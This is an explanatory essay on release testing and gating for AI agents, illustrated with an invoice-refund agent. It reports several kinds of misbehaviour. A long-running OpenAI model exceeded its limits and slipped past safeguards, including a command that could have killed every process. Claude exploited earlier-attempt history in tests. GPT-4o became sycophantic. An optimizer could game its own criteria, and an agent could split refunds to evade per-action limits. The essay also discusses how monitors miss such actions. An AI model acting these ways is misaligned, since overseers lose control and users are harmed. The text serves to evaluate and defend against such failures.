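The company also needs to keep the agent from referring too many decisions to people. Song counts an unnecessary request for help as a failure, so an agent cannot pass its safety tests by escalating everything. A new refund skill could start by requiring a person's approval for every payment. After a month, the company would know which permissions the skill had used and could remove the rest before letting it pay small refunds on its own.

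## Deciding from tests that vary from run to run: AgentAssay

Narrow permissions limit how much a wrong refund can cost, but the company still has to estimate how often its agent gets refunds wrong. Results vary from run to run, so this takes repeated tests. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an open-source program that turns such estimates into release decisions. Developers run it after changing an agent's prompt, tools or model, to check whether the agent has become worse.

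At the usual 95% confidence, one successful run rules out only success rates below 5%, because an agent that gets one refund in twenty right will still pass a single run 5% of the time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 benchmark tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them passed every time. If the benchmark had run each task only once, any of the 24 could have counted as a success.

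Repeating tests costs money, and some projects don't do it at all. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found substantial drops in quality between versions of a coding agent. The project's public tests checked its code but never measured how well the agent did its tasks, which probably explains why the drops reached users. The paper suggests that the project likely didn't measure this because of the cost of running the agent so often.

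### Three verdicts

In AgentAssay, a scenario consists of an input (such as an invoice with a complaint), the properties a good result must have, and a grader that marks each run as a success or a failure. The developer also sets a threshold, the lowest acceptable success rate. After n runs with an observed success rate p̂, the program calculates a Wilson interval, which is a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results:

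[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval lies below it, and "inconclusive" if the threshold falls inside it. The table shows an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs, tested against a threshold of 85%.

| Runs | Successes | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
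|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | Just over 85% | Pass |

A program that only compared the observed 90% with the threshold would have passed the agent after 50 runs, although the agent's true rate could easily have been 80%.

AgentAssay has a separate rule for comparing a new version with the old one. The new version fails if the drop in its success rate is statistically significant and at least δ, the smallest drop the developer cares about. It passes if the drop is not significant and there were enough runs to detect a drop of δ. Any other result is inconclusive. Without the condition on the number of runs, a team could pass almost any version by running it ten times, because ten runs rarely show a significant difference.

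The rule is weaker than Bhardwaj claims. Bhardwaj offers a proof that, with the usual settings, a version worse by exactly δ will fail at least 90% of the time. But a version can't fail if its observed drop is smaller than δ, which happens by chance about half the time when the true drop is exactly δ. With the minimum number of runs, roughly 50% of versions with that true drop would fail, 40% would be inconclusive and 10% would pass. A company that wants to block nearly every ten-point drop should set δ well below ten points and pay for the extra runs.

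### The gate and its settings

The gate blocks the release if any scenario fails, and deploys the agent if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of its behaviour. If none fails but a scenario is inconclusive or coverage is too low, a person decides. The developer chooses seven settings, shown here with invented values for the invoice agent.

| Setting | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Accepted chance of failing a good version | 5% |
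| β | Accepted chance of passing a bad version | 10% |
| δ | Smallest drop to detect | 10 percentage points |
| θ | Lowest acceptable success rate | 90% |
| C_min | Minimum coverage | 80% |
| n_max | Most runs per scenario | 200 |
| t_max | Longest total testing time | 2 hours |

The limit on runs largely determines how often a person has to decide. Bhardwaj recommends a limit of 30 for routine changes and considers it adequate for detecting drops of 15 points. However, the paper's own formula for comparing two versions gives a much higher number. For a drop from 90% to 75%, each version needs

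(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 106 runs.

With a limit of 30, many comparisons would therefore be inconclusive. Developers can configure the release pipeline to treat an inconclusive result as only a warning, and a team in a hurry might well do so. For scenarios involving payments, it seems safer to block the release until someone has reviewed the result.

AgentAssay calculates coverage as the geometric mean of five measures: the share of the agent's tools that the tests used, the share of likely sequences of steps, the variety of situations reached, the share of extreme inputs tried (such as a refund of zero), and the share of intended models tested. A zero on any measure makes coverage zero, but a low score has much less effect. If the tests used only three of ten tools and scored perfectly on the other four measures, coverage would still be 0.3^(1/5) ≈ 79%. The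 seven untested tools could include the refund tool, so the invoice company should set a separate minimum for tools.

### Stopping a test early

If the first twenty runs all succeed, another eighty may waste money. But a team can't check an ordinary test after every run and stop as soon as the result looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. AgentAssay uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which accounts for repeated checking.

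Suppose the company wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with α at 5% and β at 10%. The program keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- A success adds ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ −0.118.
- A failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) ≈ +0.693.
- The agent passes when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25.
- The agent fails when the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ +2.89.

An agent passes if its first 20 runs all succeed and fails if its first five all fail. One failure cancels about six successes, so an agent that fails once needs 26 runs to pass. On average, the test takes about 54 runs whether the agent's true success rate is 90% or 80%. (The paper's worked example gives 52 and 34, but its formulas give 54 in both cases.) A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 100, so stopping early saves nearly half the runs.

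### What the experiments found

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4. The agents handled online shopping, customer support and programming, and the study cost $227. One experiment compared ways to check for a regression, using four of the models and 25 repetitions of each set-up.

| Method | New runs per check | Average cost | Checks that reported a change |
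|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Stopping early | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Stopping early, with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

A behavioural fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describes a run, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what it cost. The program compares the average fingerprints of two versions, so it can detect when an agent has started taking more steps to reach the same correct answer.

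These results are less impressive than they look because every agent succeeded in every run, so stopping early always took the fewest possible runs. An agent that sometimes fails would need more, so the 78% saving is close to a best case. The pass-or-fail methods detected nothing because success rates did not drop.

The 86% is harder to interpret because Bhardwaj did not introduce any faults, so nobody knows whether the differences the fingerprints detected mattered to users or how many were false alarms. The paper's text also gives 79% in places where its table has 86%. Experiments with deliberate regressions are still in preparation.

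The full system needs no new runs because it analyses recorded ones. That works for checking coverage or finding where past behaviour broke rules. Bhardwaj acknowledges that it can't establish whether a new version is worse, since a new version has no recorded runs. A company can still reuse its records of the old version, which roughly halves the cost of a comparison.

Planting faults is a better way to test a test suite. *AdaT²* (2026), which generates tests for conversational agents, ran its tests on eight deliberately faulty agents in each of two domains. The tests detected all eight faults in the airline agents but only four of the eight in the retail agents. The invoice company could do the same by removing the instruction to check for earlier refunds and seeing whether its tests detect the change.

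The runs in Bhardwaj's study were also short and cost at most a third of a cent each on average. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex task with a leading model costs $5 to $15 per run. At that price, 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Running fewer scenarios is cheaper. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) used records of earlier runs to choose 10% of a set of programming tasks, and estimated the overall success rate with a median error below 5%. But a small sample could easily omit the only scenario that tests whether the agent will pay a stranger. Song would run 5–15% of the scenarios before accepting a change, but always include every safety scenario.

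### Requiring every run to succeed

A success rate of 95% sounds good until a customer has five complaints. The measure pass^k, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines it, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs of a task. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then pass^k = p^k. For five runs at 95%:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

So the agent gets all five right only about 77% of the time. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to work every time. Refunds need pass^k, because a correct second attempt does not recover money wrongly refunded on the first.

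To estimate pass^k, a developer can run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. *WRIT* (2026) gives the formula as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, this is 126/252, or 50%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the fifth power would give 59%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average.

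The calculation has to start with individual tasks, because some are much harder than others. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran current models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds, bookings and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks correctly all 20 times. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. Evidently it handled many tasks reliably and failed repeatedly on others.

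Average scores can also hide large differences in reliability. Kimi K3 averaged only nine percentage points below Claude Opus 5 but completed just 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. Smaller values of k can reveal failures too. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent software had a pass^3 of 78.8% on 17 programming tasks for engineering simulations.

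Song uses pass^k as a release criterion, with three to five runs of each test case. For ordinary quality rules, the agent might have to succeed in every run on 95% of the cases. For safety rules the requirement is 100%, so one forbidden action in any run blocks the release. Song illustrates this with invented numbers for an agent that approves product reviews. A new prompt raises the overall score from 91% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes three reviews containing personal data, so the safety rule blocks the release.

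### How many clean runs a safety rule needs

Five clean runs are weak evidence that an agent obeys a safety rule. An agent that breaks the rule once in a hundred runs has a 95% chance of getting through all five. To conclude at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs enough clean runs that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

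0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. The table gives the number of runs needed for other limits and shows what each failure rate would mean for an agent that makes 400 refunds a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 40 |
| 5% | 59 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.4 |

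These numbers are larger than much practical advice suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 50 to 100 runs for adversarial tests, but even 100 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Song's five runs per case can be enough if there are many cases, since 60 safety cases would give 300 runs. The conclusion would then apply to that mixture of cases, not to each case separately.

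A demanding test also rejects some good agents. An agent that fails only once in a thousand runs has about one chance in four of failing at least once in 299. The company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance to accept one failure in 473 runs, which supports the same conclusion. It can't decide this after seeing the failure, or keep repeating the test until it gets 299 clean runs, because even a bad agent will eventually pass by luck. If developers have fixed the agent, they can start the test again with the new version.

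At $5 to $15 per run, 299 runs would cost about $1,500 to $4,500. For some rules, a permission gate is cheaper and more reliable. If the payment connector can send money only to the original card, the company doesn't need thousands of runs to establish that the agent never pays a stranger. It can reserve test runs for mistakes that no access rule can define exactly, such as refunding a customer whose complaint is unfounded.

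### Comparing the old version with the new one

Suppose the company gives 100 test invoices to both the old and the new version of its agent. The old version gets 94 right and the new one 89. Comparing only these totals wastes information, because both versions handled the same invoices and the company can see which results changed:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 88 | 6 |
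| Old version fails | 1 | 5 |

McNemar's test uses only the seven invoices on which the versions differ. If neither version were better, each of these would be equally likely to favour the old or the new one, like a fair coin. The exact form of the test calculates how often seven tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one:

p = 2 × [C(7, 6) + C(7, 7)] / 2⁷ = 2 × 8/128 = 0.125

The factor of two makes the test two-sided, so it counts an uneven split in either direction. A split this uneven would happen about one time in eight by chance, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. With nine new failures and one new success, the probability would be 2 × 11/1,024 ≈ 0.02, which is significant. For the same case, Fisher's exact test on only the totals, 94 and 86, gives about 0.10. AgentAssay compares totals in this way, so it could miss a regression that the paired test detects.

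A p-value of 0.125 does not show that the new version is as good as the old one. With fewer than six changed results, the two-sided test can't reach significance even if every change is for the worse. Someone should therefore read the six new failures. If one of them is a payment to a stranger, the company can reject the new version for that reason alone.

Some of the seven changes may also come from variation between runs, and would disappear if the company repeated the test. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reduces this problem by running each task several times and counting it as solved only if every run succeeds. It then applies McNemar's test to the tasks that became solved or stopped being solved. Song also uses paired tests before release, but treats safety rules separately, so forbidden payments would block the new version even if their number were not statistically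 significant.

### When the numbers mislead

These calculations apply only to the kinds of scenario in the test. If the company ran one simple invoice 299 times, it would learn almost nothing about how the agent handles a complaint in another language or a partly paid bill. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs on retail tasks but only 8% on car insurance tasks. The company should choose scenarios in proportion to its real complaints and test rare but dangerous cases separately.

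Runs must also be independent. A provider may store its answer to a repeated request and return it again, in which case 299 runs provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic recommends starting every run in a clean environment, because leftover files or a shortage of memory can affect many runs at once. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts.

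The computers running the tests can change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of six percentage points on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. If the invoice company tested its old version on a fast machine and its new version on a slow one, it could mistake the effect of the hardware for a regression. Alternating the two versions on the same machines would avoid this and also spread the effect of any update the provider makes during the test across both versions.

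Grader errors do not average out with more runs. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that certain tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the problems and gave the model less restrictive software to work with, the score rose to 95%.

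A grader that misses failures is more dangerous than one that is too strict. If a grader catches only half of wrong refunds, 299 runs with no detected failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 2%. The company can estimate how many failures a grader misses by testing it on examples that people have already marked. Bhardwaj recommends fixed rules over AI graders wherever possible. For refunds, a program can check the payment records directly. Li and colleagues graded their tasks this way and found that many failed runs had ended normally after technically valid actions.

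Sometimes the grader reaches no conclusion about a run. Song counts such runs as failures for safety rules, but for quality rules leaves them out of the success rate and reports them separately. The separate report matters because the success rate doesn't show how many runs went ungraded. If 20 of 100 runs have no grade and 76 of the other 80 succeed, the success rate is 95%, even though the company has confirmed only 76 successes in 100 runs.

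False alarms become more likely when a company tests many scenarios at once. With 50 independent scenarios and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the gate would block about 92% of good releases (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). AgentAssay therefore uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and raises an alarm for the smallest only if it is at most 0.05/50 = 0.001, for the next only if it is at most 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

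The correction also makes real regressions harder to detect. The result of nine new failures against one new success, with a p-value of 0.02, would no longer be significant if it came from one of 50 comparisons. The company could instead retest every scenario with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and block the release only if a fresh set of runs confirms the drop. With 50 scenarios and no real regressions, it would retest two or three on average.

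## An automated gate over successive releases: promote, hold or roll back

An agent in active development may change several times a week, and somebody has to decide whether each new version is good enough. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a program that made these decisions for one application over four weeks. The application was a chat assistant for marketing analytics that only the company's staff used at the time. It divided the work among eight specialised agents, including one that screened incoming messages and another that worked out what the user wanted.

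Whenever a developer merged new code into the main version, the program started the new assistant in a test environment, sent it a bank of questions and calculated five scores. The study covers 38 of these runs over more than 20 internal releases, during which the main question bank grew from 59 questions to 133. Many came from real sessions with staff. Others were about product features that did not exist, or contained instructions to forget the assistant's role and print a secret access key. The team also turned failures into new questions, so that a later release could not repeat them unnoticed.

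### Five scores and their thresholds

| Score | What it measures | Threshold | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Answers with no detected fault | At least 80% | Earlier versions scored about 92–95%, which left room for new features |
| Context preservation | Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of earlier messages | At least 90% | Ordinary code handles this step, so a drop means that something broke |
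| Response time | The time within which 95% of answers arrive | Under 15 seconds | Staff gave up on slower answers |
| Safety | Attacks and forbidden requests handled correctly | At least 95% | A few requests are borderline |
| Evidence coverage | Answers that needed a source and cited one | At least 80% | Earlier versions scored 88–95%, and users expected sources for at least four claims in five |

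The thresholds for task success and evidence coverage are well below the levels the assistant achieved. They can detect a sudden collapse, but task success could fall by twelve points without crossing its threshold.

Maiorano originally included a sixth score, for helpfulness, but merged it with task success. Both relied on the same fault detector, so they rose and fell exactly together in all 38 runs. Other teams should check for such overlaps, since two scores from one detector are only one piece of evidence.

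### The decision rule

The program compares the scores with their thresholds in this order:

1. If any score is below 70% of its threshold, the decision is "roll back".
2. Otherwise, if any score misses its threshold, the decision is "hold", and engineers investigate.
3. Otherwise, the decision is "promote".

The line between hold and roll back is 0.7 × 80% = 56% for evidence coverage and 66.5% for safety. "Roll back" here means "reject", because the new version has not reached any users yet and the old one stays in place.

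Response time needs separate treatment because lower is better. The published pseudocode doesn't account for this. As written, it would reject an assistant that answers within 10 seconds, hold one that takes 14, and promote one that takes a minute. The real gate evidently worked differently, since it promoted 36 builds that all met the 15-second limit. Anyone who copies the code has to reverse the comparison and choose a rejection threshold, such as 15 / 0.7 ≈ 21.4 seconds.

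The table applies the corrected rule to three releases of the invoice agent. All the scores are invented.

| Score | Promote | Roll back | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints handled correctly | At least 80% | Below 56% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| Earlier refunds taken into account | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Response time | Under 15 s | Over 21.4 s | 11 s | 12 s | 9 s |
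| Attacks resisted | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Refunds that cite an invoice | At least 80% | Below 56% | 92% | 88% | 50% |
| Decision | | | Promote | Hold | Roll back |

Release C handles the most complaints correctly and is the fastest, but half of its refunds cite no invoice. Its four percentages average about 86%, so a gate that used an average might well have promoted it.

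The rule is much too lenient about attacks. If the company runs 100 tests in which hidden text asks for a payment to a stranger, the agent can make five such payments and still get promoted. It could make 33 and be held rather than rolled back. Song's rule is better for payments because it blocks the release after one forbidden action in any run.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* combines the two approaches. The team marks each measure "observe", "review" or "block", which decides in advance what happens if it fails. The invoice company could block a release for any payment to a stranger, ask a person to review slow responses, and only record the length of answers. Missing results can never lead to promotion under this design, whereas Maiorano's rule does not specify what happens if a score is missing.

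### What the gate rejected

Maiorano's gate promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%. Task success was 100% in both runs, and a gate with only conventional code tests would have promoted both builds. By the third run, evidence coverage had reached 100%.

Maiorano also recalculated the decisions with some scores left out. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted both rejected builds. This is weaker support for including evidence coverage than it seems, because it was the only score these builds failed, so removing it was bound to change the result. The study also has no separate judgement that the builds were bad.

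Releases tested on question banks of the same size always got the same safety score. All nine runs with 59 questions scored 97%, for example, and all eight with 106 questions scored 96%. The same few questions probably failed each time, and the releases still passed because the threshold was 95%. A team that sees this pattern should read the failures, because a fixed allowance for borderline requests can also hide an attack that works on every release.

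Over the four weeks, task success drifted down, with a low of 91.5%, and response times rose to as much as 14.6 seconds. Maiorano attributes this mainly to harder questions. That is plausible, but the assistant may also have got worse, and the changing question bank makes it hard to tell. Song's remedy is to retest both the old and the new version whenever the questions change.

### Whether people agreed with the gate

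Maiorano asked two evaluators to judge 60 answers without telling them that the gate had passed 40 and failed 20. The first evaluator agreed with the gate on 66.7% of the answers and the second on 63.3%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also have agreed with the gate on 66.7%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of accidental agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

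A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The first evaluator's kappa with the gate was 0.167 and the second's was 0.000. The published figures imply that the second evaluator rejected two of the 20 answers the gate had failed and four of the 40 it had passed, or 10% of each group. The first evaluator rejected six answers in each group.

Much of the disagreement arose because the gate failed answers for problems that a person reading only the text cannot see. Of the 20 answers, 16 failed for being too slow and the other four for technical faults, such as sending the question to the wrong agent.

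The 40 answers that passed are more worrying. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected nine of them because they were cut off, named features that did not exist, avoided the question or used the wrong language. The judge may have been wrong about some of these, but one of the two people also rejected six and the other rejected four. The gate's evidence check looks for a citation but does not establish that the source supports the claim.

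The gate rejected only two releases, both for the same fault, which is too few to estimate how often it would miss a bad one. The assistant had no outside customers, its own team wrote the questions, and the "hold" outcome never occurred. The thresholds are also specific to this application. Maiorano suggests a safety threshold of at least 99% for clinical use and, for coding agents, replacing the check on answers with tests of whether the code works.

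*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) extends the method to three layers of tests on the same application. Each layer produces its own decision, and a release needs "promote" from all three. So far, only the first layer is an automatic gate, while people decide from the results of the other two. This seems a reasonable way to introduce new tests, because the team can learn how often they raise false alarms before letting them block a release.

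### The release manifest

A company that rejects or withdraws a version has to know exactly what to run instead. Song's release manifest lists the versions of the agent's written behaviour rules, prompts, model, tool definitions and business definitions, along with the grading rules and the scores that qualified the release. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds the packaged software environment, the permissions and the approval policies.

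Song makes the whole manifest the unit of rollback, so the company restores everything on the list together. Suppose a new release of the invoice agent changes the refund tool to accept cents instead of dollars, and changes the prompt to match. Customers dislike the new prompt's tone, so an employee restores the old prompt but leaves the new tool in place. Each had passed its tests, but the two had never been tested together. The model now enters 120 for a $120 refund, and the customer receives $1.20.

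*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) compares five platforms for operating AI applications, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five store versions of prompts, but none has a built-in way to save the complete configuration as a single unchangeable release. The paper proposes a system to fill that gap, so its comparison concentrates on what the other platforms lack.

Restoring an old release does not correct the refunds the faulty one has already sent. For those corrections, Song keeps a second record for each run, which links the run to its release manifest, inputs and tool responses. The invoice company could use these records to find every customer who was paid in cents.

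### Why an optimizer may not change its own criteria

Some companies use a program called an optimizer to improve their agents. It reads the failed tests, rewrites the prompt and tests the result. Song allows an optimizer to propose a new version, but forbids it to deploy that version or change the acceptance criteria it is scored against.

Song doesn't let the optimizer edit the release criteria, because an optimizer searches for anything that raises its score. It could lower the threshold for evidence coverage from 80% to 50%, which is much easier than getting the agent to cite invoices. Deleting the failed questions would work equally well, so Song also forbids anyone to drop a failing case to make a version pass. Only the person responsible for the requirements can decide to change them if they are wrong.

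Even with fixed criteria, an optimizer may produce a prompt that works on the test questions and little else. *AgentDevel* (2026) treats each proposed improvement as a release candidate and accepts or discards it using the same examples that guided the changes, so it reserves a separate set of tests for one final evaluation. Song's method is more practical for an agent that keeps changing. Song restricts access to part of the test set, and if someone inspects a restricted case to find a fault, that case moves to the ordinary tests and a new one replaces it.

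During this search, Song keeps a candidate only if it does at least as well as the current version on every group of scenarios, does better on at least one, and takes no forbidden actions. This rule prevents an optimizer from trading safety for accuracy. Because scores vary from run to run, it would also discard many harmless candidates that happened to score slightly lower in one group. A company might allow a small margin on quality scores, but it should not allow any forbidden payments.

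### Releasing the version that passed

A company can test one version carefully and release another by accident. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a blog post from October 2026, calls the rule against this "simple to state and easy to miss". It concerns Microsoft Foundry, a platform where companies build and run agents, and recommends the following order:

1. Pin the version that users currently get.
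2. Create the new version and record its exact number.
3. Test that version.
4. Have a person approve it, then switch users to the same version.
5. Observe how it performs.

The first step matters because, according to Microsoft's documentation, any change to a Foundry agent creates a new version, even a single edit to a prompt, and by default all users immediately get the newest one. Without pinning, an untested version of the invoice agent would start handling real refunds as soon as an employee saved it.

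Recording the version number prevents a similar accident. If the test program and the release program both fetch the latest version, the first might test version 14 and the second might release version 15 an hour later, because a colleague has just created it.

Under Maiorano's rule, people review only held releases, whereas Microsoft wants a person to approve every release. Microsoft also treats each region as a separate release, because the models, tools and settings available there may differ. A company that runs the invoice agent in Europe and Asia would therefore need evidence from both.

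For the last step, Microsoft describes in a November post how a program can score live conversations. If the scores fall, the team first has to rule out causes other than the agent, such as a failing tool or a new mix of requests. A change to the grader can also lower the scores of an agent whose behaviour hasn't changed, which is a good reason to include the grading rules in the release manifest.

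Microsoft's *Manage hosted agents* explains how to stage a rollout by sending 10% of traffic to the new version and 90% to the old one. But the documentation on pinning lists traffic splitting as unsupported, so a company should check that splitting works for its own agent before relying on it.

With 400 refunds a day, a 10% share would give the new version 40. If it gets one refund in a hundred wrong, the chance of seeing no errors on the first day is 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%. The chance of seeing none in a week is about 6%. A trial of this size should therefore last at least several days, even if nothing goes wrong at first.

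### Hundreds of changes a day

These checks take time, and *The Agentic SDLC* (Anderson, 2026), published by the American insurer GEICO, argues that security review checkpoints can no longer keep up with AI coding agents, which can revise a program hundreds of times a day. Anderson cites research in which critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after an AI had revised code five times without security checks in between. By the time a reviewer looks at the code, it may have been getting worse for hours. Anderson also cites a figure that developers dismiss 65% of the problems AI tools flag during code review, so human review may already be weak.

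Anderson proposes checking code while the agent writes it, with a new security check at least every five revisions. Gates remain as a safety net and a source of records for auditors. People set the policies, handle exceptions and still authorise releases to production. The objection is therefore mainly to making people inspect every change, which an automated gate can avoid.

But automated tests take time too. Maiorano's full set of 133 questions took about 13 minutes. Running it after each of 300 changes a day would take roughly 66 hours, so the company would need at least three test systems working around the clock, and more for agents that do longer tasks.

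Song reduces the work by using four levels of tests. The first checks the ordinary code around the model without calling the model, and can finish in a fraction of a second. The second runs a small selection of scenarios before a change joins the main version. The third runs the full set, and the fourth compares the new release with the old one on the restricted cases. If 300 edits lead to 20 merged changes and one release, only the quick checks have to run 300 times.

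This makes the reply to Anderson fairly convincing for the tests, but less certain for the people who must handle the exceptions. If the gate held 5% of 300 daily changes and each took 20 minutes to investigate, reviewers would spend five hours a day on them. Maiorano's study doesn't help estimate the real figure, because its gate never held anything.

People who reviewed only the exceptions would also miss whatever the gate wrongly accepts, such as the answers in Maiorano's study that named nonexistent features. The invoice company should therefore have someone read a random sample of the cases that passed. Reading 20 cases a day would take an hour at three minutes each, and any faults the reader found could become new test questions.

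## An OpenAI model paused because its tests had missed failures

An automated gate can detect only the faults that its tests cover. OpenAI ran into this problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods, the one that disproved a famous geometry conjecture in May 2026. The company monitored the model while some staff used it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model exceeded its limits in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

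Earlier models usually gave up when something blocked them and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, which helps with hard problems but also creates more chances to do something nobody has authorised. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unauthorised action at each step. In a task of 20 steps, the chance of at least one such action is about 0.2%. In a task of 5,000 steps it is

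1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The figures are invented, but they show why short tests can miss a fault that affects more than a third of long tasks.

Safeguards that judge one action at a time can also fail on long tasks. If the invoice agent needs approval for refunds above $200, it could settle a $450 complaint with three refunds of $150. Each refund is within the limit, but the finance manager would probably have refused the total. Detecting the problem requires a check that considers all three refunds together.

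### Tests made from real failures

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into adversarial tests that put the model back into situations where it had gone wrong. It wants such tests to resemble real tasks in length as well as content, since a ten-minute test can't reveal a failure that begins in the third hour. OpenAI also found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, though it gives no figures. A release criterion needs this link between test results and behaviour in use.

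OpenAI's models remembered their instructions less well as a task went on, so the company also trained the model to remember them. After that training, the model stayed within its limits for longer.

A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions as it develops. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect what happened and let the work continue if it was a false alarm. But the user wants the task finished, so they may be too quick to continue. For the most serious alarms, it seems better to involve someone else, as OpenAI later did by having its monitoring system page the safety and security teams.

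### What the replay caught and missed

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It didn't publish the number of cases or the share caught, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards catch half of such actions or nearly all.

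The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that could have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its rating, but a company should normally rate an action by the damage it could have done, so that a dangerous action isn't rated as minor just because it happened to do no harm.

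OpenAI acknowledges that a replay doesn't always reproduce the misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. A case that ends without harm may therefore provide no evidence about the monitor. The remedy is to run each case several times and calculate the catch rate only from the runs in which the model misbehaves again. If it misbehaves in five of ten runs and the monitor catches four of those, the catch rate is 80%, even though nine of the ten runs contain no undetected misbehaviour.

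Replaying known failures is an easy test if engineers designed the safeguards around those same failures. A company can make the test harder by using some incidents only in the replay, as Song restricts access to part of the test set.

OpenAI concluded from its tests that it could restore limited internal access, but it did not say what result would have kept the model offline. As of 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It was still adjusting them because the first version was deliberately cautious and interrupted work unnecessarily. OpenAI should repeat the replay after each adjustment, since each one changes what the replay tested. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools.

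In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz welcomes the pause but worries that such a pause counts as good news. He argues that learning from use works if developers find the underlying problem, but that patching one failure after another is dangerous. OpenAI's best answer is probably the training on remembering instructions, since forgetting them could cause many different failures. The new tests are closer to patches. If a repaired model passes them and then fails in some unrelated way, the developer has fixed only the known failures, not their cause.

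### GPT-4o and the testers OpenAI overruled

The tests gave no warning of the long-running model's failures. In an earlier case, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, despite having received a warning. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

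OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

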